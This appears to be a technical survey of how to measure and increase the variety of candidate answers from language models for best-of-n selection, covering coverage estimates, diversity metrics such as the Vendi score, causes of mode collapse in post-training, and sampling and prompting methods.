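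Pooling scores across tasks can greatly overstate ρ. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 6 points between generator averages and 8 points among candidates from one generator, so ρ was 0.36. If the tasks' average scores also have a standard deviation of 20 points, the pooled correlation is (400 + 36)/(400 + 36 + 64), or 0.87. With this value and the single-task standard deviation of 10, the formula predicts a gain of 5.5 points from ten draws instead of the correct 12.3. Averaging MSB and MSW over tasks before calculating ρ avoids this error.

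### Plotting coverage and the best score

A plot against n needs fewer assumptions than a formula. For coverage, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out how the counting formula from the first section gives the chance that a random subset of the log contains a success. Averaging this chance over the six tasks gives the following.

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
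|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage from the log | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% | 83% |
| If all tasks were equally hard | 50% | 75% | 88% | 94% | 97% |

The beta-binomial model with α = β = 1 predicts n/(n + 1), which matches the log exactly, but only because the example's counts are so regular. Yu and colleagues ran a fairer test on votes. They fitted the model to four attempts per problem on half of their GSM8K problems and predicted the accuracy of a 32-attempt vote on the other half. The predictions were off by 3.3 to 4.8 points, compared with 18 to 24 points for a model that did not account for differences in difficulty.

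*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an unbiased estimate of the expected best score among n candidates, using the scores of N independent draws. When the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the score in position i is the best of a random subset of n with probability (i − 1 choose n − 1) / (N choose n). The estimate is the average of the scores weighted by these probabilities. For example, if five candidates score 4, 6, 6, 7 and 9, then for n = 2 the weights on the last four are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the expected best is 7.5. It is 6.4 for one candidate, 8.1 for three, 8.6 for four and 9 for five. The last value is just the top score, so estimates for n close to N depend on very few candidates.

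If the main run will use ten prompts with five candidates each, the subsets should have that composition too. Drawing at random from all the candidates together would measure a different kind of pool from the one the main run will use. A confidence interval for the average curve should come from resampling whole tasks, because resampling single attempts ignores the differences between tasks.

The curve ends at the number of attempts logged, and extrapolating further depends on tasks that the pilot has barely measured. At 50 attempts, the model with α = β = 1 predicts 98% coverage for the six tasks, but coverage stays at 83% if task F is impossible. Five failures are too few to tell whether it is. As a rule of thumb, N failures and no successes are consistent with a success rate of up to about 3/N, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts.

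A better fitting method can extract more information from a short log, but it cannot remove this limit. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that fits a beta distribution to each task's observed success rate. This method treats zero successes in five attempts much like zero in 5,000. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) accounts for the difference by fitting to the counts, using ten samples per question. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of several beta distributions and reports intervals for the results. A mixture can represent a group of very hard tasks alongside a group of easy ones, which a single beta distribution often cannot.

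### Duplicate rates and the Vendi score

Essays, plans and product names have no final answer to compare, so most similarity measures for them start with an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Similar texts get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

The duplicate rate is the share of candidates whose similarity to some earlier candidate exceeds a threshold. It depends on both the generator and the pool size. A generator that picks at random among 50 equally likely ideas will produce about 9% duplicates in 10 draws and 57% in 100, so duplicate rates are comparable only between pools of equal size.

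The threshold can also determine which prompt appears to produce fewer duplicates. Suppose that, of ten candidates from an old prompt, four exceed a similarity of 0.8 to an earlier candidate and one exceeds 0.9. Of ten from a new prompt, two exceed 0.8, and both also exceed 0.9. The new prompt then halves the duplicate rate at a threshold of 0.8 but doubles it at 0.9. An analyst who tries both thresholds can report whichever result they prefer. To prevent this, the analyst can have people label a sample of pairs as duplicates or not, then set the threshold that best matches their labels before comparing the prompts.

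*The Vendi Score* (2022) defines a measure of diversity that has no threshold. The score is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues of K/n, where K is the table of similarities between all n items. It ranges from 1, when all the items are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common.

Suppose a pool has three candidates, where A and B have a similarity of 0.8 and C has a similarity of zero to both. A pair with similarity x has eigenvalues 1 + x and 1 − x, and an unrelated item has an eigenvalue of 1, so the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix K are 1.8, 0.2 and 1. Dividing by three gives 0.600, 0.067 and 0.333. The entropy, the sum of −λ ln λ over these values, is 0.306 + 0.181 + 0.366 = 0.853. The Vendi score is e^0.853, or 2.35, so the three candidates count as a little over two distinct ones. If B were an exact copy of A, the score would be 1.89, which is below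 2 because one of the two distinct texts would make up two-thirds of the pool.

Mean pairwise distance is simpler and more common, but it can give the same value for very different pools. A pool with five copies each of two unrelated texts has a mean distance of 25/45, or 0.56. A pool of ten different texts, each 0.56 from every other, has the same mean distance. The Vendi score is 2 for the first pool and 6 for the second. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 measures on sets built to vary in the number of categories, the evenness of their sizes or the distance between them. Several measures beat mean pairwise distance on all three, and Graph Entropy did best overall. Each set held 10,000 items, so the ranking may not hold for a pool of ten candidates.

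The choice of embedding can matter more than the choice of measure. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the Vendi scores were 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models. With an embedding of style, they were 3.3 for people and 1.57 for models. The models' essays were nearly as varied in meaning as the people's but much more uniform in style. Someone choosing an argument would care about variety in meaning, while someone choosing an opening line would care about variety in style.

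### Whether the variety reaches better candidates

The embedding distance between candidates can rise because the generator has reworded the same idea. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people whether pairs of correct solutions to the same mathematics problem used the same approach. Each of the 80 pairs received two labels, which agreed for 80% of the pairs. The researchers then rewrote solutions without changing the approach. Even small changes in wording or notation pushed solutions with the same approach farther apart, by both word overlap and embedding distance, than original solutions with different approaches. When this happens, no threshold on these measures can separate duplicates from new ideas.

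Lee and colleagues had better results when they asked a language model, GPT-5.2, to group solutions by approach. It matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs, and on 62 of the 64 pairs where both people had agreed. This method costs more than computing embeddings, but the expense is manageable for a small pilot. When the researchers used such groupings as a training reward, however, the generator learned to score well with the grouping model without broadening its approaches, so the number of groups is more reliable as a measurement than as a training target.

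Different candidates still help only if some of them are better. In the example above, adding C to A and B raises the Vendi score from 1.38 to 2.35, whether C is excellent or gibberish. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) includes the items' quality in the score, which guards against gibberish, but best-of-n selection depends on the top candidate, not on a blend of quality and spread.

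The pilot log allows a direct test, which is to pick ten of each task's candidates for their spread and ten at random, then compare the coverage or best score of the two sets. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison on GSM8K, using a method that favours sets of solutions with widely separated embeddings. The selected sets were much more varied than ordinary samples, but their coverage with ten candidates was 91.5%, against 92.5% for ordinary sampling, and the share of correct solutions fell from 68.2% to 50.2%. A judge would have had more wrong candidates to reject, with no increase in the number of problems that had a correct candidate.

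The same method did help with ambiguous database questions. A request for employees "with managers in the NYC office" may mean that the managers work there or that the employees do, and a good set of queries covers both readings. Selecting for spread found more of the valid readings than ordinary sampling did at the same precision, over much of the precision range. The differences between embeddings matched differences that mattered to this task, whereas on GSM8K they mostly did not.

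Selecting for spread did even worse in document retrieval. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) found that the methods that maximised the Vendi score or average pairwise distance of the retrieved passages gave the worst answers on every dataset it examined. The useful passages were close to the question and to each other, so these methods replaced them with irrelevant ones. Across the 38 models compared in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), embedding distance on its own had no clear link to shared errors between models.

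Counting approaches is more relevant to selection, and Lee and colleagues found that sets of candidates with distinct approaches gained more from extra computation when answering. But the count can fall while coverage rises. In one of their experiments, training a small model with a reward for varied text cut the number of approaches in 16 correct solutions from 2.3 to 1.5. Coverage with 32 attempts still rose from 60.3% to 65.9%, because the success rate of a single attempt had nearly doubled.

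## Why one model repeats itself

When a pilot shows that one model's candidates are too similar, the remedy depends on the cause. A user can quickly change the prompt or temperature, but if training has removed alternative answers, the user needs another model.

In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical responses. For example, in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B gave only about 18 different answers to 100 requests to "name a shade of blue". Most explanations start with post-training. A developer first trains a base model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked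 the better one. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training makes those with high rewards more likely.

### How training narrows the output

If nearly all the stories in a fine-tuning set are about a brave child in a village, the model learns to write good stories, but it also learns to write about brave children in villages. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate what a response is about from how the model words it. The developer usually wants to change only the wording, but fine-tuning changes both. The researchers collected stories from base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A language model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes.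 Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, variety fell as the models fitted the data more closely and as the number of examples grew.

More fine-tuning data does not always have this effect. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small models to answer opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Their collision ratio is the chance that two of the model's answers match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as people do. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After training on more than about 3,000 real answers, all four models' ratios stayed within 10% of 1 on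 all three surveys. Training on a small set could reduce variety, however. On one survey, the fourth model's ratio rose from near 1 to 2.22 before more data brought it back down. These results are compatible with those of Springer and colleagues if fine-tuning on enough data makes a model's answers as varied or as uniform as the data.

Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier evidence that annotators tend to prefer responses that are likely under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model trained on these preferences will score familiar phrasing slightly higher.

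Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which includes no credit for variety. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time, an equally good answer B 30% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. A and B earn the same reward, but A turns up twice as often, so training reinforces it more and its lead over B tends to grow. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this loss of variety to the objective of maximising average reward.

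The chat format may also contribute. Assistants receive each message inside a template that marks who is speaking, and a model may associate that template with the habits it learned in post-training. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that structured chat templates led to less variety in meaning and topic than a simpler prompt format. It tested only those two styles and relied on automatic measures.

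### The algebra of sharpening

To keep reinforcement learning from changing a model too much, many developers subtract a penalty for distance from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. Write π₀(y) for the reference model's probability of response y, π(y) for the new probability, r(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training then maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

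The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π is from π₀. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, at the maximum the derivative with respect to π(y) has the same value for every response. That derivative is r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β, and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two responses a and b,

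π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × e^([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

Suppose responses a and b start out equally likely, and a's reward is higher by 0.2. With β = 0.1, the exponential is e², or 7.4, so a gets 88% of their combined probability. With β = 0.05, it is e⁴, or 55, and a's share rises to 98%. If these are the only two responses, this small difference in reward leaves ten draws at β = 0.05 with only a 17% chance of including b.

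The penalty does prevent complete collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every response keeps a probability above zero if the reference model gives it one. Equally rewarded responses also keep their original ratio, but a bonus for typical text changes it. If the reward includes α ln π₀(y), the new probabilities are proportional to π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) times the factor for the rest of the reward. With α = β, three equally good responses with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up at 78%, 20% and 2%, and the effective number of answers falls from 2.2 to 1.5.

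### Losses at each stage

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, so it cannot show how much variety each stage removes in practice. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured this in 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developer published a copy after each stage. The versions follow three routes from one base model. The Think models reason at length before they answer, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

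The researchers drew 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 on 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers. They measured differences in word choice, differences in meaning, logical contradiction and the Vendi score. The table below shows the mean distance between sentence embeddings as a percentage of the base model's.

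| Route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think's fine-tuning data, about 2.3 million examples, came from just two teacher models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and then trained on examples from more sources, which restored some of the lost variety. This supports the narrow-data explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because the two routes also differed in their starting models and kinds of example.

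Across the 15 tasks, the average Vendi score for 16 outputs fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while variety in wording held steady or rose. On a story-writing task, Think's stories became more varied in wording, with that score rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but more similar in meaning, with the distance between them falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

The RL-Zero models trained without a KL penalty and kept 93% of the base model's variety, which counts against the claim that maximising reward causes collapse by itself. One possible reason is that their training was far from its end point, since they solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think. On the same benchmark, the reinforcement learning stage of Instruct removed 37% of the base model's variety, so the effect of this stage depends on the task and on the model it starts from.

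Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell by between 8% and 32% on the six tasks with checkable answers, but variety rose on only two of the 15 tasks, and only slightly. Reasoning aloud was therefore not the cause of the lost variety. The experiment did not test the effect of the chat template.

### Calibration of next-token probabilities

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the probabilities that 14 models assign to possible next tokens. It calls a token valid if it can lead to an acceptable response, and identifies two faults.

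The first reason a model repeats itself is that a few valid tokens get too much of the probability. When asked for a random city anywhere in the world, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered Valparaíso, Chile. Raising the temperature moves probability towards less likely tokens, but tens of thousands of those are invalid. Each invalid token has a tiny probability, but their combined share can grow large before the rare valid tokens gain much.

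The second fault is that valid tokens do not always rank above invalid ones. In one test, a model had begun a story with "In". The 208th most likely next token produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which the judge model scored 7 out of 10. The 10,002nd produced a story set in Eco-Station 42, which scored 10. A sampler that keeps only the top-ranked tokens cannot keep the 10,002nd without also keeping the 208th.

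To separate the faults, the researchers gave a filter the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they were, and it kept that many from the top of the ranking. The filter achieved full validity and variety when the task was to name a random US state, so the ranking was right and only the probabilities were too concentrated. Even this filter fell short when the task was to produce random numbers with a limited sum, so there the ranking was at fault as well as the probabilities.

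Small losses of variety multiply over a long response. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved this for a simplified model in which probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. As the required share of valid responses approaches 100%, each step that offers a choice multiplies the fraction of maximum variety by at most one half, so ten such steps leave at most 1/1,024 of the valid responses in effective use.

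On open-ended prompts, sampling only from valid tokens for the first two steps gave a mean embedding distance of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best conventional filter and 0.25 without a filter. These figures are approximate because the judge model's labels of which tokens were valid matched people's judgments only about 81% of the time.

Both research groups attribute the repetition to the probabilities the model has learned, not just to the sampling method. Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open which training stage concentrates these probabilities, so the cause could be narrow fine-tuning. The groups disagree about what a user can recover. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at generation time are not enough, but sixteen draws are too few to tell a removed answer from a rare one. The token rankings show that many good alternatives remain at very low probabilities, as expected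 from the algebra of training with a KL penalty. Ordinary sampling will rarely produce them, but a different prompt may make some of them likely.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Different models also give similar responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations, selected 100, and had each of 25 models answer every selected query 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. In 79% of the combinations of model and query, the average embedding similarity between the 50 responses exceeded 0.8. Between two different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The 50 most similar responses to a query came from about eight models on average, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

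The similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 between responses to unrelated queries is a weak baseline, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated queries suggests. The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. The count would be one if every model had its own distinct style, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable.

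The best-known example in the original study is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated it with 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study has a human baseline, so they can't show that models repeat themselves more than people do on these prompts.

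### When less variety is better

Training should make wrong answers rarer, and that alone reduces variety. On GSM8K, the Olmo base model is right on 56% of single attempts and Think on 93%, while every version reaches 94% to 97% coverage with 16 attempts. Majority voting raises the base model to about 80% and leaves Think almost unchanged. Think, the less varied model, is therefore much better than the base model when a majority vote picks the answer, and about as good when a perfect judge picks it.

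Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance between all outputs and then between correct outputs only, to separate the variety lost by removing errors from the variety lost in other ways. On IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, about 83% of the loss remained among correct outputs. The figure was 57% to 64% on mathematics, and on the coding benchmarks MBPP and HumanEval it was 38% and under 10%, respectively.

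Less variety among correct outputs is not necessarily harmful. If a mathematics problem needs one right answer, a second way of reaching it doesn't help the judge. Variety matters more when acceptable outputs differ in quality, as programs do in speed and stories do in most respects. On the story-writing task, post-training cut the Vendi score from 6.9 to about 2.6, but the post-trained models' stories beat the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. Those comparisons were between individual stories, so they do not show which model's best story out of 16 would be better.

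A fall in coverage is clearer evidence of harm on tasks with right answers. On HumanEval, Think solves more problems than Instruct with a single attempt (87.7% against 81.2%), but Instruct has higher coverage with 16 attempts (98.2% against 95.7%). A user with a reliable test suite would do better with Instruct, although the gap is only about four of the benchmark's 164 problems. Concentration is more obviously harmful when the model's most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, majority voting lowered every model's accuracy.

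### Diagnosing a model

Comparing versions of the same model on the same tasks can show which cause is responsible. A reasonable design uses the base and post-trained versions, two differently worded prompts and two temperatures, with 16 candidates per task for each of the eight combinations. For each combination, the analyst records the single-attempt success rate, the coverage and the effective number of acceptable answers.

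Base models often don't follow instructions, so the prompt should be a text to continue, such as the opening of a story. The post-trained model should receive this text both with and without its chat template, to separate the template's effect from training's effect.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The base model has lower single-attempt success but higher coverage | Post-training made useful answers rare |
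| The base model's answers vary more, but its coverage is no higher | Post-training mostly removed errors or redundant solutions |
| Removing the chat template brings new acceptable answers | The template narrows the output |
| A new prompt brings new acceptable answers | The alternatives remain in the model |
| A higher temperature adds mostly unacceptable answers | Next-token probabilities are poorly calibrated |
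| Both versions are equally narrow | The cause is the original training data or the task itself |

In the last case, a sample of human answers can show whether the task itself is narrow. If two people's answers match 20% of the time and two of the model's answers match 50% of the time, the collision ratio is 2.5, so the task explains only part of the repetition.

Many commercial models have no public base version. Their users can still vary the prompt and temperature, and can test how much the model repeats itself by, for example, asking for a random US state in 200 separate conversations. If all 50 states were equally likely, about 2% of pairs of answers would match. A rate of 50% would mean the model was in effect choosing between two states. This test requires no judge, but a model that repeats the same few states may still produce varied candidates for the user's own task.

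## Getting varied candidates from one model

The easiest way to vary one model's candidates is to change a sampling setting, and the hardest is to retrain the model, with several ways of changing the prompt in between. Most experiments on these methods measured variety or coverage without having a judge pick a single winner, so they do not show that the selected candidate succeeds more often.

### Temperature and truncation

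Changing the temperature takes no extra compute. At temperature T, the sampler raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. But bad tokens greatly outnumber good ones, so evening out the probabilities can shift much of the total to bad tokens. Suppose two good tokens have probabilities of 90% and 9%, and 1,000 bad ones share the remaining 1% equally. At T = 1.5, the second good token rises to 13%, but the bad ones together rise to 29%. At T = 2, the bad ones reach 72%, and the second good token falls to 7%, below its original 9%.

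Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, and min-p keeps every token with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. In the example, top-k with k = 2 and T = 2 gives the good tokens 76% and 24% and excludes the bad ones. But the number of good tokens changes from step to step, since there may be only one in a sentence about the capital of France and there are thousands at the opening of a story.

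Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried many temperatures and cutoffs for each filter and chose the setting that gave the most varied outputs while keeping at least 80% of them valid. Top-k gave the most varied outputs on average, followed by min-p, while top-p did no better than no filter. The scores varied a lot around their averages, so the order of the filters is uncertain. Newer and larger models still mix valid and invalid tokens in their rankings. In one step of a story by Qwen3.5-35B, valid tokens kept appearing among invalid ones as far down as rank 80,000. Across nine sizes of older models, the larger ones separated valid tokens from invalid ones only slightly better.

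The best temperature depends on the task. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* found that coverage with ten candidates was highest at a temperature of 1.2 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on GSM8K. On the ambiguous database questions, high temperatures produced malformed queries that would not run, so the number of valid readings stopped rising. A pilot should therefore compare temperatures by coverage, or by selected success if the judge is available, rather than by how varied the text looks.

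### Varied instructions

A user can also write a set of instructions once and attach a different instruction to each attempt, which adds only a few input tokens per candidate. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this method with GPT-4o-mini on MBPP, a set of 399 short Python problems. They drew 100 candidates per problem at a temperature of 0.6 and measured coverage.

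| Addition to the prompt | Coverage with 100 candidates | Word similarity between candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.1% | 0.215 |
| One of 10 programming instructions | 89.9% | 0.163 |
| One of 13 roles | 82.6% | 0.206 |
| A line from the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" | 81.6% | 0.217 |

The instructions led to about 31 more solved problems, the roles to about two more, and the nonsense to about two fewer. The instructions probably helped more because they concerned the program itself. One asked for pure functions that don't change state, another for tests before code, and another for low memory use. The roles mostly described a personality, such as a "disruptor" who is bold and fearless, which probably does little to change the algorithm a model uses. On a sample of 100 MATH problems, a similar set of instructions raised coverage from 73% to about 80%.

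Instructions can also make candidates worse. One of the ten was to write a quick prototype without concern for edge cases, although a hidden test suite is likely to check them. Wang and colleagues advise testing each change on its own before adding it to the mixture. An instruction with a low average score may still be worth keeping if its candidates solve tasks that the others miss.

### Why a mixture of prompts can help

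Suppose one prompt solves task A in 50% of attempts and task B in 10%, and a second prompt does the reverse. Both succeed 30% of the time on average. Ten attempts at each task with just one of the prompts will nearly always solve its better task but have a 35% chance of all failing on its worse one, so coverage is about 83%. If the ten attempts are split evenly between the prompts, the chance that all ten fail on a given task is 0.5⁵ × 0.9⁵, or 1.8%, so coverage rises to 98%.

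Wang and colleagues generalise this idea in a theorem with two conditions. The first, variation, is that changing the prompt must change the chance of failure on every task that at least one prompt can solve. Specifically, the logarithm of the failure probability must differ from its mean over prompts by an average of at least some positive number μ₁. The second, fidelity, is that for each prompt in the mixture, the chance that n attempts all fail, taken over all the tasks, must be at most 1 + ε times the chance with the original prompt, where ε is less than 1. In the example, ε is zero because the two prompts are equally good overall.

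According to the theorem, under these conditions the mixture leaves no more tasks permanently unsolved than the original prompt does, and the other failures disappear faster, by a factor that grows in proportion to μ₁²n/(1 + ε). Larger differences between prompts increase the gain, and a loss of quality reduces it.

The statement about speed is too strong. Suppose one prompt solves task A half the time and never solves B, and the other does the reverse. Both conditions hold. If each of two attempts uses a prompt picked at random, each task stays unsolved with probability 0.75², or 56%, but the theorem's upper bound is 12.5%. The last step of the proof subtracts every task that the original prompt never solves, but the argument justifies subtracting only the tasks that no prompt solves.

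A weaker result still holds for two or more attempts. A random mixture of prompts fails no more often than the prompts do on average when each is used alone, and it fails less often if their success rates on a task differ. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which also explains why coverage falls when tasks differ in difficulty. In the last example, using a single prompt for both attempts leaves 62.5% of tasks unsolved on average, compared with 56% for the mixture.

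### Injected ideas and rephrased questions

Idea injection gives the model a way to solve the particular problem, whereas an instruction such as "write tests first" suits any programming task. A model, which Wang and colleagues call the thinker, first proposes several ideas. Each attempt's prompt then combines the original question with one of them. For a function that splits a string into groups of nested brackets, one idea was to keep a running count of open brackets, and another was to use a stack. These lead to different programs, and a bug in one need not appear in the other.

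The thinker can be the model that writes the solutions, another model, or several models. Wang and colleagues measured the following coverage with GPT-4o-mini writing 100 solutions per problem.

| Benchmark | Problems | No ideas | Its own ideas | GPT-3.5-turbo's ideas | Ideas from four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 200 | 78.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| MATH | 100 | 73.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 79.0% |
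| HumanEval | 164 | 90.9% | 93.3% | 92.1% | 95.1% |

Some of these gains are small in absolute terms. Using its own ideas, the model solved three more MATH problems and four more HumanEval problems. The MMLU-Pro result is the hardest to interpret because the questions are multiple-choice. A pool that included every option would have 100% coverage without any reasoning, so a judge would benefit only if it were good at telling right options from wrong ones.

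Wang and colleagues tested how closely an addition should relate to the question by comparing five kinds, drawing 40 candidates per problem and repeating the experiment five times. From least to most similar to the question, the additions were baking tips, general study or problem-solving advice, solution ideas, rephrasings, and an exact repetition. Coverage rose with similarity up to solution ideas, then fell. The theorem's two conditions help explain this. A baking tip lowers quality because it distracts the model without suggesting a new method. An exact repetition is less distracting but also doesn't prompt a different approach. A solution idea changes the method and keeps the attempt on the task.

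Rephrasing the question can still help. On HumanEval with ten candidates, the best of three rephrasing variants raised coverage by 6.5% to 13.7% in relative terms, depending on the model. Translating the question into Chinese and back raised coverage by up to 5.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Choosing the best variant after seeing the results makes such gains look larger than a new user should expect. A rephrasing may also drop a condition from the question, and then every candidate generated from it solves the wrong problem.

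Having many ideas matters because a bad idea affects every candidate that receives it. On HumanEval, coverage was clearly lower when all the attempts shared one idea than when they used 50 or 100. A stronger thinker, DeepSeek-V3, gave better results than a weaker one. For the same number of output tokens, requesting 10 or 50 ideas in one call worked better than requesting them one at a time, and both approaches solved more problems than plain sampling. Wang and colleagues still recommend trying general instructions first, since these use about as many output tokens as the original prompt. On MATH, idea injection beat Dipper, a method that searches for a good set of prompts in advance, and used fewer tokens.

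A higher temperature would have provided some of the benefit over plain sampling. When Wang and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0 to 1.4 on HumanEval, the best coverage with varied instructions was only 2.6% higher than the best with plain sampling, and the best with injected ideas was 1.3% higher. The prompt changes also helped when the model reasoned step by step, with relative gains of up to 4.7% for GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval and 7.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 on APPS, a set of competition programming problems.

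Stronger models gained less. Qwen2.5-7B's own ideas raised its coverage on HumanEval from 90.9% to 95.7%, but Qwen2.5-72B's own ideas left its coverage at 96.3%. Ideas from four models raised the larger model's coverage to 98.2%, which halved its failures, but only from six problems to three. HumanEval leaves too little room for improvement to measure how much a current model would gain on harder work.

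These are all coverage results. Wang and colleagues also ran two tests with a language model as judge, but the judge didn't have to choose a single winner in either. In the mathematics test, a problem counted as solved if any of the judge's top ten solutions was correct. In the programming test, the judge wrote ten unit tests, and passing one of them was enough. Varied prompts helped in both tests, but a user who has to submit a single program can't assume the same gain in selected success.

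### Several answers in one response

When a model writes each candidate in a separate call, no candidate can depend on the others. Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, prove a limit on how much dependence can raise coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is right, if each candidate's own chance of success stays the same. If ten candidates each have a 10% chance of being right and are independent, coverage is 65%. If they each keep that 10% chance but exactly one of them is always right, coverage is 100%. No arrangement of ten candidates can gain more than these 35 points over independent ones.

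On hard tasks, the possible gain from coordinating candidates is much smaller. If each candidate has a 1% chance of success, ten independent candidates give 9.6% coverage, and perfect coordination gives only 10%. Avoiding repetition alone therefore gains almost nothing, so a method for such tasks must make success more likely, as a good solution idea can.

Helcig and Jaggi's sampler works with diffusion language models, which fill in a whole response over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. It generates ten responses in parallel and makes each less likely to use a token that others already have in the same position. On GSM8K with LLaDA-1.5, the method raised coverage by 6.75 points over independent sampling, but raised majority-vote accuracy, a form of selected success, by only 2.46 points.

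A user can make an ordinary chat model's answers partly depend on one another by asking for ten different answers at once. The model writes each answer as a continuation of the earlier ones, so it can avoid repeating them. This works well for names, titles and short ideas. It is less suitable for long programs or proofs, which have to share one response, and an early misreading of the task may carry over to every answer. Idea injection avoids fitting long answers into one response by asking for a list of ideas and developing each in a separate call.

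Verbalized sampling prompts the model for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." A program then picks one joke at random according to the stated probabilities. Describing a whole distribution is meant to lead the model to include answers it would otherwise rarely give. But the model writes the probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would produce each answer. Best-of-n selection doesn't need the random pick, because every answer can go to the judge.

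Simply asking for a list may work just as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked two models for up to 100 answers to simple questions and apparently measured the share of possible answers that each list contained.

| Request | GPT-4o | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| The same request, with probabilities | 87.2% | 93.8% |
| Original verbalized-sampling prompt | 77.6% | 89.3% |

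The probabilities do not explain all of GPT-4o's loss with the original prompt. A plain request in a similar system-prompt format scored 76.3%, so the format seems to have mattered more. The experiment did not measure selected success, since it counted different answers without ranking them.

### Random string seeds

Language models are poor at making random choices. To get around this, *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random string and then use a fixed rule to turn it into a choice. With five options, for example, the model might add up the numerical codes of the characters, divide by five and use the remainder. Different strings can lead to different options, even if the model is strongly biased toward one of them. The paper reports that the choices are nearly ideally random and that longer reasoning improves the randomness, but that the method works best on highly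 capable models.

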